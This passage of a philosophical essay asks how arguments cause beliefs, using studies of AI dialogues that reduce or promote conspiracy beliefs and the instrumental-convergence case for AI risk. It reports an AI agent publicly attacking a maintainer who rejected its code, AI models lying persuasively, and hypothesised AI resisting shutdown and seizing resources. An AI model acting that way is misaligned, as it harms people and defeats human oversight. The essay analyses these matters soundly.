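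Bouterse accepts this and thinks it helps Lewens. If we ask why Millikan believed in electrons and Ehrenhaft did not, the existence of electrons can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both men. But we can also ask why Millikan believed in electrons rather than in sub-electrons, as he might have done. The answer to that may be that the world contains electrons and no sub-electrons.

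Whether the facts about charge made a difference to Millikan's belief in electrons depends on what he would have believed if there had been sub-electrons, with charges smaller than the electron's. The historian Gerald Holton found from Millikan's notebooks that he had left many drops out of the results he published in 1913. Allan Franklin later reanalysed the missing drops and found that they would hardly have changed the result. But if Millikan would have thrown out *any* drop that suggested a smaller charge, he would have believed in electrons even if sub-electrons had existed, and the facts about charge made less difference to his belief than we might suppose.

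Asking the same question also answers another of Bloor's arguments, that scientists' experience never fully determines which theory they accept. Bouterse agrees, but points out that evidence can influence a choice without settling it. To establish that the evidence was irrelevant, Bloor would have to show that scientists would have found the same theories equally well supported whatever they had observed.

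### Changing one thing at a time

We need to know what kind of change to imagine when we ask what someone would have believed if things had been different. James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, which he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, offers an answer. When the air pressure falls, the reading on a barometer falls too, and a storm often follows. But nobody could bring on a storm by pushing the needle down. To find out whether barometer readings cause storms, we would have to move the needle independently of the air pressure and see whether the weather changed.

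Woodward calls a suitable change an intervention. Suppose we want to know whether *X* causes *Y*. In slightly simplified form, an intervention on *X* has to meet four conditions:

1. It alone fixes the value of *X*, overriding whatever usually does so.
2. It does not affect *Y* except through *X*.
3. It does not itself result from something that affects *Y* by another route.
4. It leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were.

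A doctor who gives patients a useless drug may break the second condition, because the patients may recover just from knowing that someone is treating them. An experimenter who sets the barometer after looking at the sky breaks the third condition.

*X* is a difference-maker for *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. We can measure the size of the difference by comparing two settings of *X*, which we can call *x* and *x′*, in the same background circumstances *B*:

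effect = *Y*(set *X* to *x*, in *B*) − *Y*(set *X* to *x′*, in *B*)

If chance is involved, we compare the average values of *Y*, or the proportions of people who end up with a belief. The background matters because the same essay may convince someone who trusts its author and leave everybody else unmoved. On this theory, omissions can also be causes. A gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, and never having heard a good objection can likewise be a cause of someone's belief.

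Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, argues that psychologists explain what people think and do by saying how the outcome would have been different if an intervention had changed some factor, which may be a mental state. But mental states are awkward to intervene on. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, discusses John Campbell's worry about the first condition. To fix one of Anna's beliefs from outside, we would have to stop her own reasoning from influencing it, perhaps by hypnosis. We might then learn little about how she reasons when nobody interferes.

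Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by changing what people read or hear. But Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, warns that such interventions are likely to be "fat-handed", meaning they change several things at once. When we give Anna the essay, we give her premises and a conclusion, but we also let her know that an intelligent person is worried, and we may frighten her. If she then believes the conclusion, any of these could have made the difference.

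### An invented experiment

A comparison between several groups can separate some of these influences. Suppose that researchers recruit 300 people, half of whom trust the author of Anna's essay. They divide them at random into three groups of 100, each with 50 people who trust the author and 50 who do not. The first group reads the essay, which we will assume gives a sound argument. The second reads nothing on the subject. The third reads a version that is just as fluent and reaches the same conclusion, but has a serious flaw in its reasoning. These are the numbers of people who then believe the conclusion, all of them invented:

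| What the group read | Trust the author | Do not trust the author | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| No argument | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 15 of 100 |
| Flawed but fluent argument | | | 35 of 100 |

Reading the sound argument raised belief in the conclusion by 25 percentage points, since 40 of its readers believe the conclusion, compared with 15 of the people who read no argument. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should be alike in other respects.

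Trust explains much of the split among the readers. If Anna trusts the author and Ben doesn't, that is probably part of why only she was convinced. The essay doesn't explain the difference between them because both read it, just as the electron didn't explain the difference in Bloor's example. But trust has its effect largely through the essay. Reading it raised belief by 40 points among people who trust the author and by only 10 points among the rest. The researchers also didn't decide who trusted the author, and people who do may be more anxious in general or have more friends who work on AI. To show that trust itself made the difference, the researchers would have to vary it, for instance by telling only some readers about the author's successful predictions.

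The flawed version persuaded 35 people, so 20 of the 25 points came from features the two versions share, such as their style and most of their premises. The argument's soundness added only the other 5. So the argument largely explains why these readers were convinced, but mostly through those shared features rather than because it was a good argument.

With real groups of this size, a difference of 5 points could easily be luck. Researchers would need nearly 1,500 readers of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This is one reason it is much easier to show that arguments persuade people than that good arguments persuade them more than bad ones do.

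The experiment satisfies methodological symmetry. A researcher needs her own judgement to write the flawed version, but her opinion of the essay does not affect how many people believe its conclusion afterwards. She could run the same experiment with an essay she thinks is wrong and might find that its argument made just as much difference.

However, the experiment doesn't show why Anna believes the conclusion. If the essay stopped nobody from believing it, then 25 of the 40 believers hold their belief because of the essay, and the other 15 would have believed the conclusion anyway. If the essay did stop some people, more than 25 of the believers owe their belief to it. Anna could belong to either group. Eronen argues that psychology in general has this problem, because researchers can keep other influences constant only by averaging over many people, and an average doesn't show what influenced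 any one of them. So although Davidson was right that we need causation to explain the "because" in "Anna believes it because of the argument", an experiment on groups gives us at most a probability that this sentence is true.

### Asking people why

Asking Anna may not settle her case. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people are often wrong about what influenced their judgments. In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone denied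 it.

People can also credit something with an influence it did not have. Nisbett and Wilson gave students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out one or two descriptive passages, such as one about the baby's messy crib. Readers found the extract equally moving with or without these passages. But most of those who had read the crib passage said it had made the extract more moving, and students who hadn't read it in the story predicted that it would. If one paragraph of the essay struck Anna as especially convincing, she could make the same kind of mistake about it.

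Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own judgements, they often rely on general ideas about plausible causes. An outsider with the same ideas would give the same explanation. On this view, people are often right about their reasons because their general ideas happen to fit the case.

Critics thought this went too far. The shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right, and the last pair may really have looked better by the time they reached it. If so, a shopper who said she chose it for its quality reported her operative reason correctly, but didn't know why the quality had seemed higher. This objection can account for the stockings but not the Updike passages, and it fits well with the Edinburgh view that someone can have a reason without knowing what made it convincing.

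Studies of "choice blindness" are harder to explain in this way. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but three times out of fifteen they used a conjuring trick to hand over the *other* photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. When they didn't notice, they readily explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and sometimes mentioned features that only that face had. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

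People may have few reasons for preferring one stranger's face to another. But in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg published a similar experiment on moral opinions. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or current political issues, and secretly reversed the wording of two statements before discussing the answers with them. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as the one they had rated, and many argued fluently for the opposite of the view they had first expressed. These arguments could not have caused their original answers, because the arguments supported the other side.

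These experiments show that a sincere and sensible explanation of a belief can be false, whether or not the belief is true. An investigator should therefore be as cautious about Anna's story of how the essay convinced her as about Ben's story of why it didn't. But the experimenters set out to mislead people, so their results don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Someone who has worked through a proof, for example, can usually show that she did by repeating the steps.

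### Taking the evidence out

Researchers can now use conversations with AI models to vary the reasons people receive. A model can answer whatever a participant says, and researchers can tell it what kinds of argument to use. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their own reasons for believing with evidence against the theory. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought such beliefs satisfy emotional needs and so resist counterevidence.

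The result suggests that evidence made the difference, but people may have changed their minds because they deferred to an apparently neutral machine or liked having a patient listener. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested such explanations by removing possible causes one at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, explained why, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4 under one of several sets of instructions and rated the theory again.

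In the standard conversation, average belief fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. It fell by about as much when the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds (9.1 points), when they presented the conversation as a debate (11.9), and when they told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them (11.6). Halving the length of the AI's replies did not weaken the effect either. But when they told the AI to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI still said that the theory was false, so simply hearing its opinion had little effect.

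A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, included a comparison group who talked to the AI about something irrelevant, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. That group's belief in their chosen theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 for the standard conversation. A single message that replied to participants' reasons, with no further discussion, reduced belief by 11.8 points. So most of the effect doesn't require a conversation, though it may require a reply to the person's own reasons. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans just after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Participants who discussed their suspicions with an AI gave up more of their belief than people who read a general fact sheet or talked to the AI about something else.

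Trust made some difference, as in the invented experiment. When Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, they found that the conversations worked better on people who trusted AI more. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with about two more points of belief reduction. But belief still fell by nearly 11 points among people with fairly low trust. They also cite a 2025 study in which participants changed their minds about as much when they thought they were talking to a human expert.

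Most of the people whose belief fell in the first experiment said that the AI's facts and logic had persuaded them. These reports alone would be weak evidence because, as Nisbett and Wilson would point out, most of us think facts and logic *ought* to persuade people. But the reports agree with the comparison between groups, which did not depend on self-knowledge.

The intervention was still fat-handed because, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge, their instructions removed several features together. The AI was not allowed to use evidence, so it turned to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events in question, such as the victims of 9/11, which some participants might have found irritating. The AI also almost never cited sources or experts in these conversations, so part of the apparent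 effect of evidence may have been the effect of authority. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed smaller effects of the other things the researchers varied.

Experiments on political opinion also suggest that factual claims help to persuade people. In a 2025 study that Costello and colleagues cite, AI models tried to influence how people would vote in the Canadian and Polish elections, and were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from making factual claims. In another 2025 study, on political issues in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most effective strategy they tried was telling a model to use many facts and as much evidence as possible. They also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

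So evidence and argument can make a difference even to beliefs that many psychologists expected them not to change. This counts against any sociologist who thinks the reasons people exchange are only for show, but not against Bloor, who allows reasons among the causes of belief. It doesn't yet give Bloor's critics what they need, either. The AI's evidence was mostly good, but removing it also removed its appearance of being good, so the result doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

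### Good evidence and convincing fakes

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 participants each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then had an AI argue for or against it, and allowed the AI to lie. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories, as participants stated them, as false.

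In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing against the conspiracy theory reduced belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it increased belief by 13.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger, giving them an average of 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against. In the second experiment, with ordinary GPT-4o, the effects were again nearly equal, although about 23% of the checkable claims for the conspiracy theories were false, compared with fewer than 5% of the claims against them.

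If the quality of evidence had a large effect on people during a conversation, we would expect the arguments against the conspiracies to have worked better. They may have had an advantage that something else cancelled out. The participants had picked theories they found somewhat plausible, so the AI arguing for those theories may have had an easier task. The experiments can't rule this out because the two sets of arguments had opposite conclusions. The invented experiment avoids this problem by giving both versions of the essay the same conclusion.

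In the third experiment, the AI was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments on either side. Arguments against the conspiracies worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but arguments for them now raised it by only 4.6. This smaller rise is weaker evidence that truth has persuasive power than it seems, because part of the change came from the AI not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations it did not argue for the theory as told, and often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its unrestricted effect. It did this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so an argument made of true statements could still be a bad one.

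The restriction limited what the AI could offer people, without making them better at judging it. But an honest arguer will usually find more convincing material for a true conclusion than for a false one. So truth can influence how many people come to hold each belief, even if each person responds only to how good the evidence seems.

Two other results suggest that participants were at least somewhat sensitive to quality. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the AI later told people that it had misled them and corrected its false claims, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. If a belief weakens when the evidence for it is corrected, it presumably depended on that evidence. But the correction was another persuasive message from an AI,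 and Costello and colleagues did not test whether a *dishonest* correction would have undone the effects of honest arguments just as well.

Psychologists had compared strong and weak arguments long before this. In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students listen to a proposal that they should have to pass an extra examination to graduate. The strength of the arguments mattered more to students who thought the change would affect them, while the speaker's expertise mattered more to those who thought it would come too late to affect them. This helps explain when people attend to arguments. But the researchers had chosen their strong arguments by testing which ones produced favourable thoughts in other students. "Strong" therefore meant roughly "convincing to students", so the experiment couldn't show whether good arguments are more convincing than bad ones.

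Logic problems can help show whether an argument's quality affects belief, because we can tell whether an answer is right without asking whom it convinces. In "The Selective Laziness of Reasoning" (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve simple logic problems and give their reasons. Later they showed people one of their own answers, and their argument for it, as if it came from somebody else. Many people failed to recognise it, and more than half of those rejected the argument. They were more likely to reject it if the answer was invalid. So people do respond to validity to some extent, at least when they think they are judging someone else's reasoning. But the people who had given valid answers may have been better reasoners in general, and so better judges too.

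No experiment described here fully separates the effect of good evidence from that of evidence that merely looks good. Researchers could do better by writing sound and flawed arguments for the same conclusion, matching them for length, style and number of claims, and deciding at random who reads which. But the result would depend on how well they hid the flaw. The two versions must have the same effect on a reader who has no way to notice the flaw, but will have very different effects if it is glaring. The 5 points in the invented experiment therefore apply only to one flaw, in one essay, and to readers with a certain amount of knowledge and time, so they don't measure the effect of soundness in general.

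Researchers could learn more by also varying the readers' chances of finding the flaw, for example by letting half of them look up the sources or discuss the essay with someone who disagrees. If this increased the sound version's persuasive advantage over the flawed one, we could conclude that soundness affects belief by helping the argument survive scrutiny. If the advantage stayed the same, we would have to doubt that the readers who praised the argument's quality had been responding to that quality.

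## Whether the force of an argument can explain belief in AI risk

So far Anna's essay has had a conclusion but no premises. Suppose its author gives the best-known argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an early version in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014).

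Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. A robot that somebody has unplugged plays no chess, so this one has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. It could also play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to take over other machines. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, because very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. We can set out the argument from there to catastrophe in five premises:

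1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals and are far better than humans at planning and at carrying out their plans.
2. Whatever final goal such a system has, it will nearly always be more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and controls more resources.
3. A system this capable will recognise this and act on it, unless something about its goals prevents it.
4. At least one such system will have goals that do not prevent it.
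5. People will be unable to stop that system.

If all five are true, an AI system will control resources that people need, and people will lose control of their future and perhaps lose their lives. But few readers are certain of any premise. Someone who gives each one a 75% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should think there is a 24% chance that all five are true. Someone who gives each a 25% chance should put that chance at 0.1%. So people who differ by 50 percentage points on each premise can differ by a factor of more than 200 on whether all five are true.

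### Where informed people dissent

Real disagreements are about that large. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute arranged a long debate between eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that, at the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. The reasons they gave show which premises divide informed people, although neither group got its estimate by multiplying five numbers. The answers that Field (2025) collected from 111 AI researchers and engineers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also show this.

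Both groups in the debate thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the sceptics expected a very long gap between that point and AI so capable that humans no longer determine what happens. Their median date for humans losing that control was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. Other people doubt that such systems will pursue goals at all. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own.

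The sceptics tended to accept that AI systems might seek power for the sake of other goals. They objected that theory shows only that this is possible, not likely, and that deception and violence are risky ways to get things and use a lot of resources. Field's respondents were split too, with 51% agreeing that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.

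Participants also disagreed about the goals AI systems will have. One sceptic expected the systems to absorb human values, since people train them on human data. A concerned participant thought a system could imitate human behaviour without sharing the thinking behind it, much as a person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal.

Finally, the sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard. That can't be the main disagreement, because when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the medians were still 32% and 1%. A more basic doubt is whether AI could get out of control at all. About a third of Field's respondents agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly.

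Almost none of this dissent is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly divides the two sides' views into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The sceptics mostly denied that an AI catastrophe is likely this century, not that it could happen. One of them, for example, called a 1% risk high.

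### Three explanations of Anna's belief

Anna read the essay and now believes its conclusion. One explanation is that the argument is sound. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so an investigator who gives this explanation is committed to agreeing with Anna about AI, which breaks methodological symmetry. The explanation also leaves out what happened to Anna. And because the investigator can't explain Ben's disbelief in the same way, she violates sameness of type as well. The investigator can still accept only the mildest reading of symmetry, on which every belief has some cause.

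She might try to rescue the explanation by adding that Anna would have rejected an unsound argument, which is at least a claim about Anna. But to test it, we would need one version of the essay with true premises and another with false ones. Nobody yet knows which premises about future AI are true, so we could only test whether Anna notices a bad inference.

A rival explanation is that Anna believes in AI risk because her circle does. This names a cause, and an investigator can find out whom Anna talks to without having any opinion about AI. The explanation satisfies sameness of type if Ben's circle explains his disbelief, but it satisfies methodological symmetry only if the investigator looks into both circles. Someone who traces belief in AI risk to a social scene in San Francisco and disbelief to common sense has not looked into both, and neither has someone who thinks believers followed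 the argument while sceptics are protecting their salaries.

There is some evidence that people's estimates of AI risk depend on the views of their own circles. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how various events before 2030 would change their estimates. For the concerned group, one of the most informative events was at least three of five named alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend, halving their own estimates of the risk. The group's median would be 6% if this happened and 32% if it did not. For the sceptics, the most informative event was a change of mind among superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters themselves. The sceptics' median would be 1% if superforecasters changed their minds and 0.02% otherwise.

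This need not be conformity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests that if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something new. Anna's friends may also have been convinced by the same argument and then sent her the essay. In that case, her circle explains how she came to read the argument, but we still need to know why it convinced any of them.

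The remaining explanation is that Anna encountered the argument, found it rigorous by standards she already held, and changed her mind because of it. Any of these three claims could be false. She may have heard only a friend's summary, relaxed her standards because she liked the conclusion, as Newton-Smith's slave owner did, or already been convinced. An investigator can look into all of this without deciding whether AI is dangerous, so the explanation satisfies methodological symmetry. It is close to a minirat account, with the added claim that the reasons it cites caused the belief.

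Ben's belief can be explained in the same way. He met the same argument, found it unconvincing by standards he already held, and kept his opinion. Rosenberg and colleagues describe such standards among the sceptics in their study, who doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are much use for forecasting and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from a different precedent, the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

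A sociologist will ask where these standards came from. Most of the evidence about forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years, and people who do well on such questions learn not to expect upheavals. Field borrows the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's contrast between an engineering approach, which starts from the problems of existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which reasons about very advanced ones. Both groups' standards are local norms in the Edinburgh school's sense.

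So this explanation also satisfies sameness of type, at least for Anna and Ben. But the argument was a difference-maker only for Anna's belief, because Ben already disbelieved the conclusion before he read it. His standards explain why the essay didn't change his mind, but we would need earlier causes to explain his original opinion.

The template won't fit everyone. The reader who stopped thinking about the essay because he owns shares in an AI company applied no standards to it, and many sceptics have never met the argument. Field found that 63% of respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. People who knew the idea well or fairly well were less likely than the others to think that future AIs will be tools without goals (29% compared with 41%). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be right, but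 worry about AI could also have led people to read about it. An investigator who looks for gaps in the sceptics' reading should also look for gaps in the believers' reading. Field found that the safety researchers in the sample knew less than the others about some technical parts of machine learning.

### Tomorrow's rain

Even if AI does cause a catastrophe, that catastrophe is not a cause of Anna's belief, because it hasn't happened yet. Lewens makes the same point about the weather. Someone may correctly believe that it will rain tomorrow, but tomorrow's rain did not cause her belief.

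This removes the asymmetry that Newton-Smith found in perception. Isabel's chair causes her true belief that she is sitting on it, but a future event does not cause a forecast of it. All the causes of Anna's and Ben's opinions lie in the past, whichever of them turns out to be right.

A shared cause is a partial substitute. Today's clouds can cause both a forecast of rain and the rain. Similarly, the way companies now train AI systems might be one cause of Anna's worry, because she has read about it, and might later cause a catastrophe. Her belief would then be connected with what made it true. But an investigator can't say this today without taking a side on whether such training leads to catastrophe. Waiting may not help much, because Anna believes that AI *could* cause a catastrophe, and humanity flourishing in 2100 wouldn't show that the risk was never there.

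Beliefs about what AI systems have already done are different. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used software library for drawing graphs, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI. When Shambaugh read it, he came to believe that an AI agent had attacked him. The attack both caused this belief and made it true. If a human prankster had written the post, Shambaugh might have formed the same belief, but we would have had to cite the prankster to explain it. Newton-Smith's asymmetry therefore applies here, with the same limits it had for chairs.

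The agent's attack on someone who was in its way looks like a small instance of what the argument predicts. But a nasty blog post is far less serious than human extinction, and people who connect the two rely on further premises, such as that future agents will be far more capable and that nobody will be able to stop them. So an incident like this can directly cause a belief about AI agents, but it can usually support belief in AI risk only when combined with an argument.

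Observation seems to matter more to sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would estimate the risk of existential catastrophe if, by the end of 2030, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concluded that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The sceptics' median estimate would be 1% with such a finding and 0.1% without one. Without one, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to about 23%. Both observation and its absence can therefore influence both sides.

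It doesn't influence everyone in the same direction, though. One concerned participant said that the finding would make her a bit *less* worried, because it would show that the tests were working. Forecasters also disagreed about a real case from 2026, when the AI company Anthropic decided to withhold its Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some treated the decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and so expected a major government to restrict an AI release soon. Others argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary. This disagreement fits Bloor's view that nothing is evidence without further assumptions.

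### What happens when people hear the case

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. As Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they asked the audience before and after how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they already knew about the subject:

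| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what we would expect if the argument changes people's minds when they first encounter it and has little effect afterwards. But there was no comparison group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The newcomers may have deferred to a confident speaker, or felt they should give a higher number the second time. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, too few to support any conclusion about experts.

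Before the talk, people who already knew a great deal about the subject did not give significantly higher estimates than newcomers. This is some evidence against the view that the argument convinces people who understand it. If hearing the argument made a lasting difference, the people who knew more should have arrived more worried. Perhaps the talk's title attracted only unusually worried newcomers. The effect may also fade, or people who read further may meet good objections. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience only at the event, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

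Field did have a comparison group. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four readings: a summary of the case by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy that was mainly about other technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no clear difference between the readings. Respondents liked Russell's best. Field thinks the result reflects two stable worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. However, only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per reading, and an experiment that small could easily miss a fairly large effect.

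In their written comments, some respondents applied standards of their own. One objected that the reading extrapolated naively from a set of data points, and said that if this worked he would be rich from the stock market. That reason for rejecting an argument would also apply to a similar argument that AI will be safe.

The 2023 debate gave people much more time. It followed a larger 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about extinction. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. So over eight weeks, Rosenberg and colleagues had the sceptics read about it, question experts and discuss it on a forum. They also paired sceptics with concerned participants for video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned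 participant 31. By the end, both groups could state each other's best arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

Even these small changes did not all come from the debate. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which sounds more like the effect of an argument.

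By 2025 some of the predictions from the 2022 tournament could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But across all the questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk, so the results don't settle whose estimates of extinction deserve more trust.

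The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a large panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters' average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, about halving the gap between the groups, though 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The most likely cause of the rise is what AI systems did in the meantime, although a survey can't show this.

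In the next survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. These estimates are not comparable with those from 2023, because a catastrophe on this scale need not be existential. But they suggest that experts' worry depends heavily on the pace of AI progress, which they will soon be able to observe.

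### What limited convergence shows

The 2023 debate shows that further argument did little to change the minds of people who had already formed a view about AI risk, but it does not show that arguments played no part in forming that view. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament, where the experts had already tried to change their minds, so anyone easily persuaded by the case for AI risk would not have qualified as a sceptic.

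The gap could also last even if both sides respond sensibly. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current estimates. But the two groups started with different probabilities, and it is doubtful that rationality requires people to start with the same ones.

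The distance between two groups' estimates is a poor measure of whether they are responding to reasons. Suppose a new consideration should multiply the odds anyone assigns to an AI catastrophe by five. A reader who starts at 0.1% should move to about 0.5%, and one who starts at 25% should move to 62.5%. Both have responded correctly and by the same factor, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to 62.

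Disagreements outside AI also show limited movement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had worked with their opponents on a joint study. When asked whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

The debate counts against the idea that a forceful argument will persuade anyone who understands it. The sceptics understood the case for AI risk well enough to summarise it, but most of them did not change their views. The argument's force depended on standards that only one group held, as Barnes and Bloor would expect. It doesn't follow that the two sets of standards are equally good. Rosenberg and colleagues also leave open how much motives other than accuracy shaped both groups' views, and their results can't settle this.

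### Calling an argument rigorous

A follower of Bloor may object that "found it rigorous" expresses the historian's own verdict, because "rigorous" is a word of praise. If a historian writes that Anna found the argument rigorous and that Ben failed to be convinced, readers can tell that she agrees with Anna.

She can partly avoid this through her choice of words. "Rigorous" can describe an argument whose author defines the terms, states every premise and answers the obvious objections, and a bad argument can have all these features. She can also check whether she would describe Ben the same way, as someone who found the argument speculative by standards he already held. If that description seems too generous to Ben, her description of Anna was probably too generous as well.

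The objection also points to a more serious danger, that the explanation may be empty. If the historian's only evidence of Anna's standards is that the essay convinced her, then "she found it rigorous by her standards" adds nothing to "it convinced her". The historian needs other evidence, such as whether Anna accepted other arguments of this kind, including some with conclusions she disliked. If Anna accepts long theoretical arguments that AI is dangerous but dismisses equally long arguments that it is safe, her standards are not what the historian took them to be. Anna's own account of what persuaded her isn't enough, since people often get this wrong.

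The historian still has to exercise some judgement. To establish that Anna followed the argument, the historian has to know what follows from its premises and notice if she misread one of them. But that is a judgement about a few inferences, and two historians who disagree about AI could both make it.

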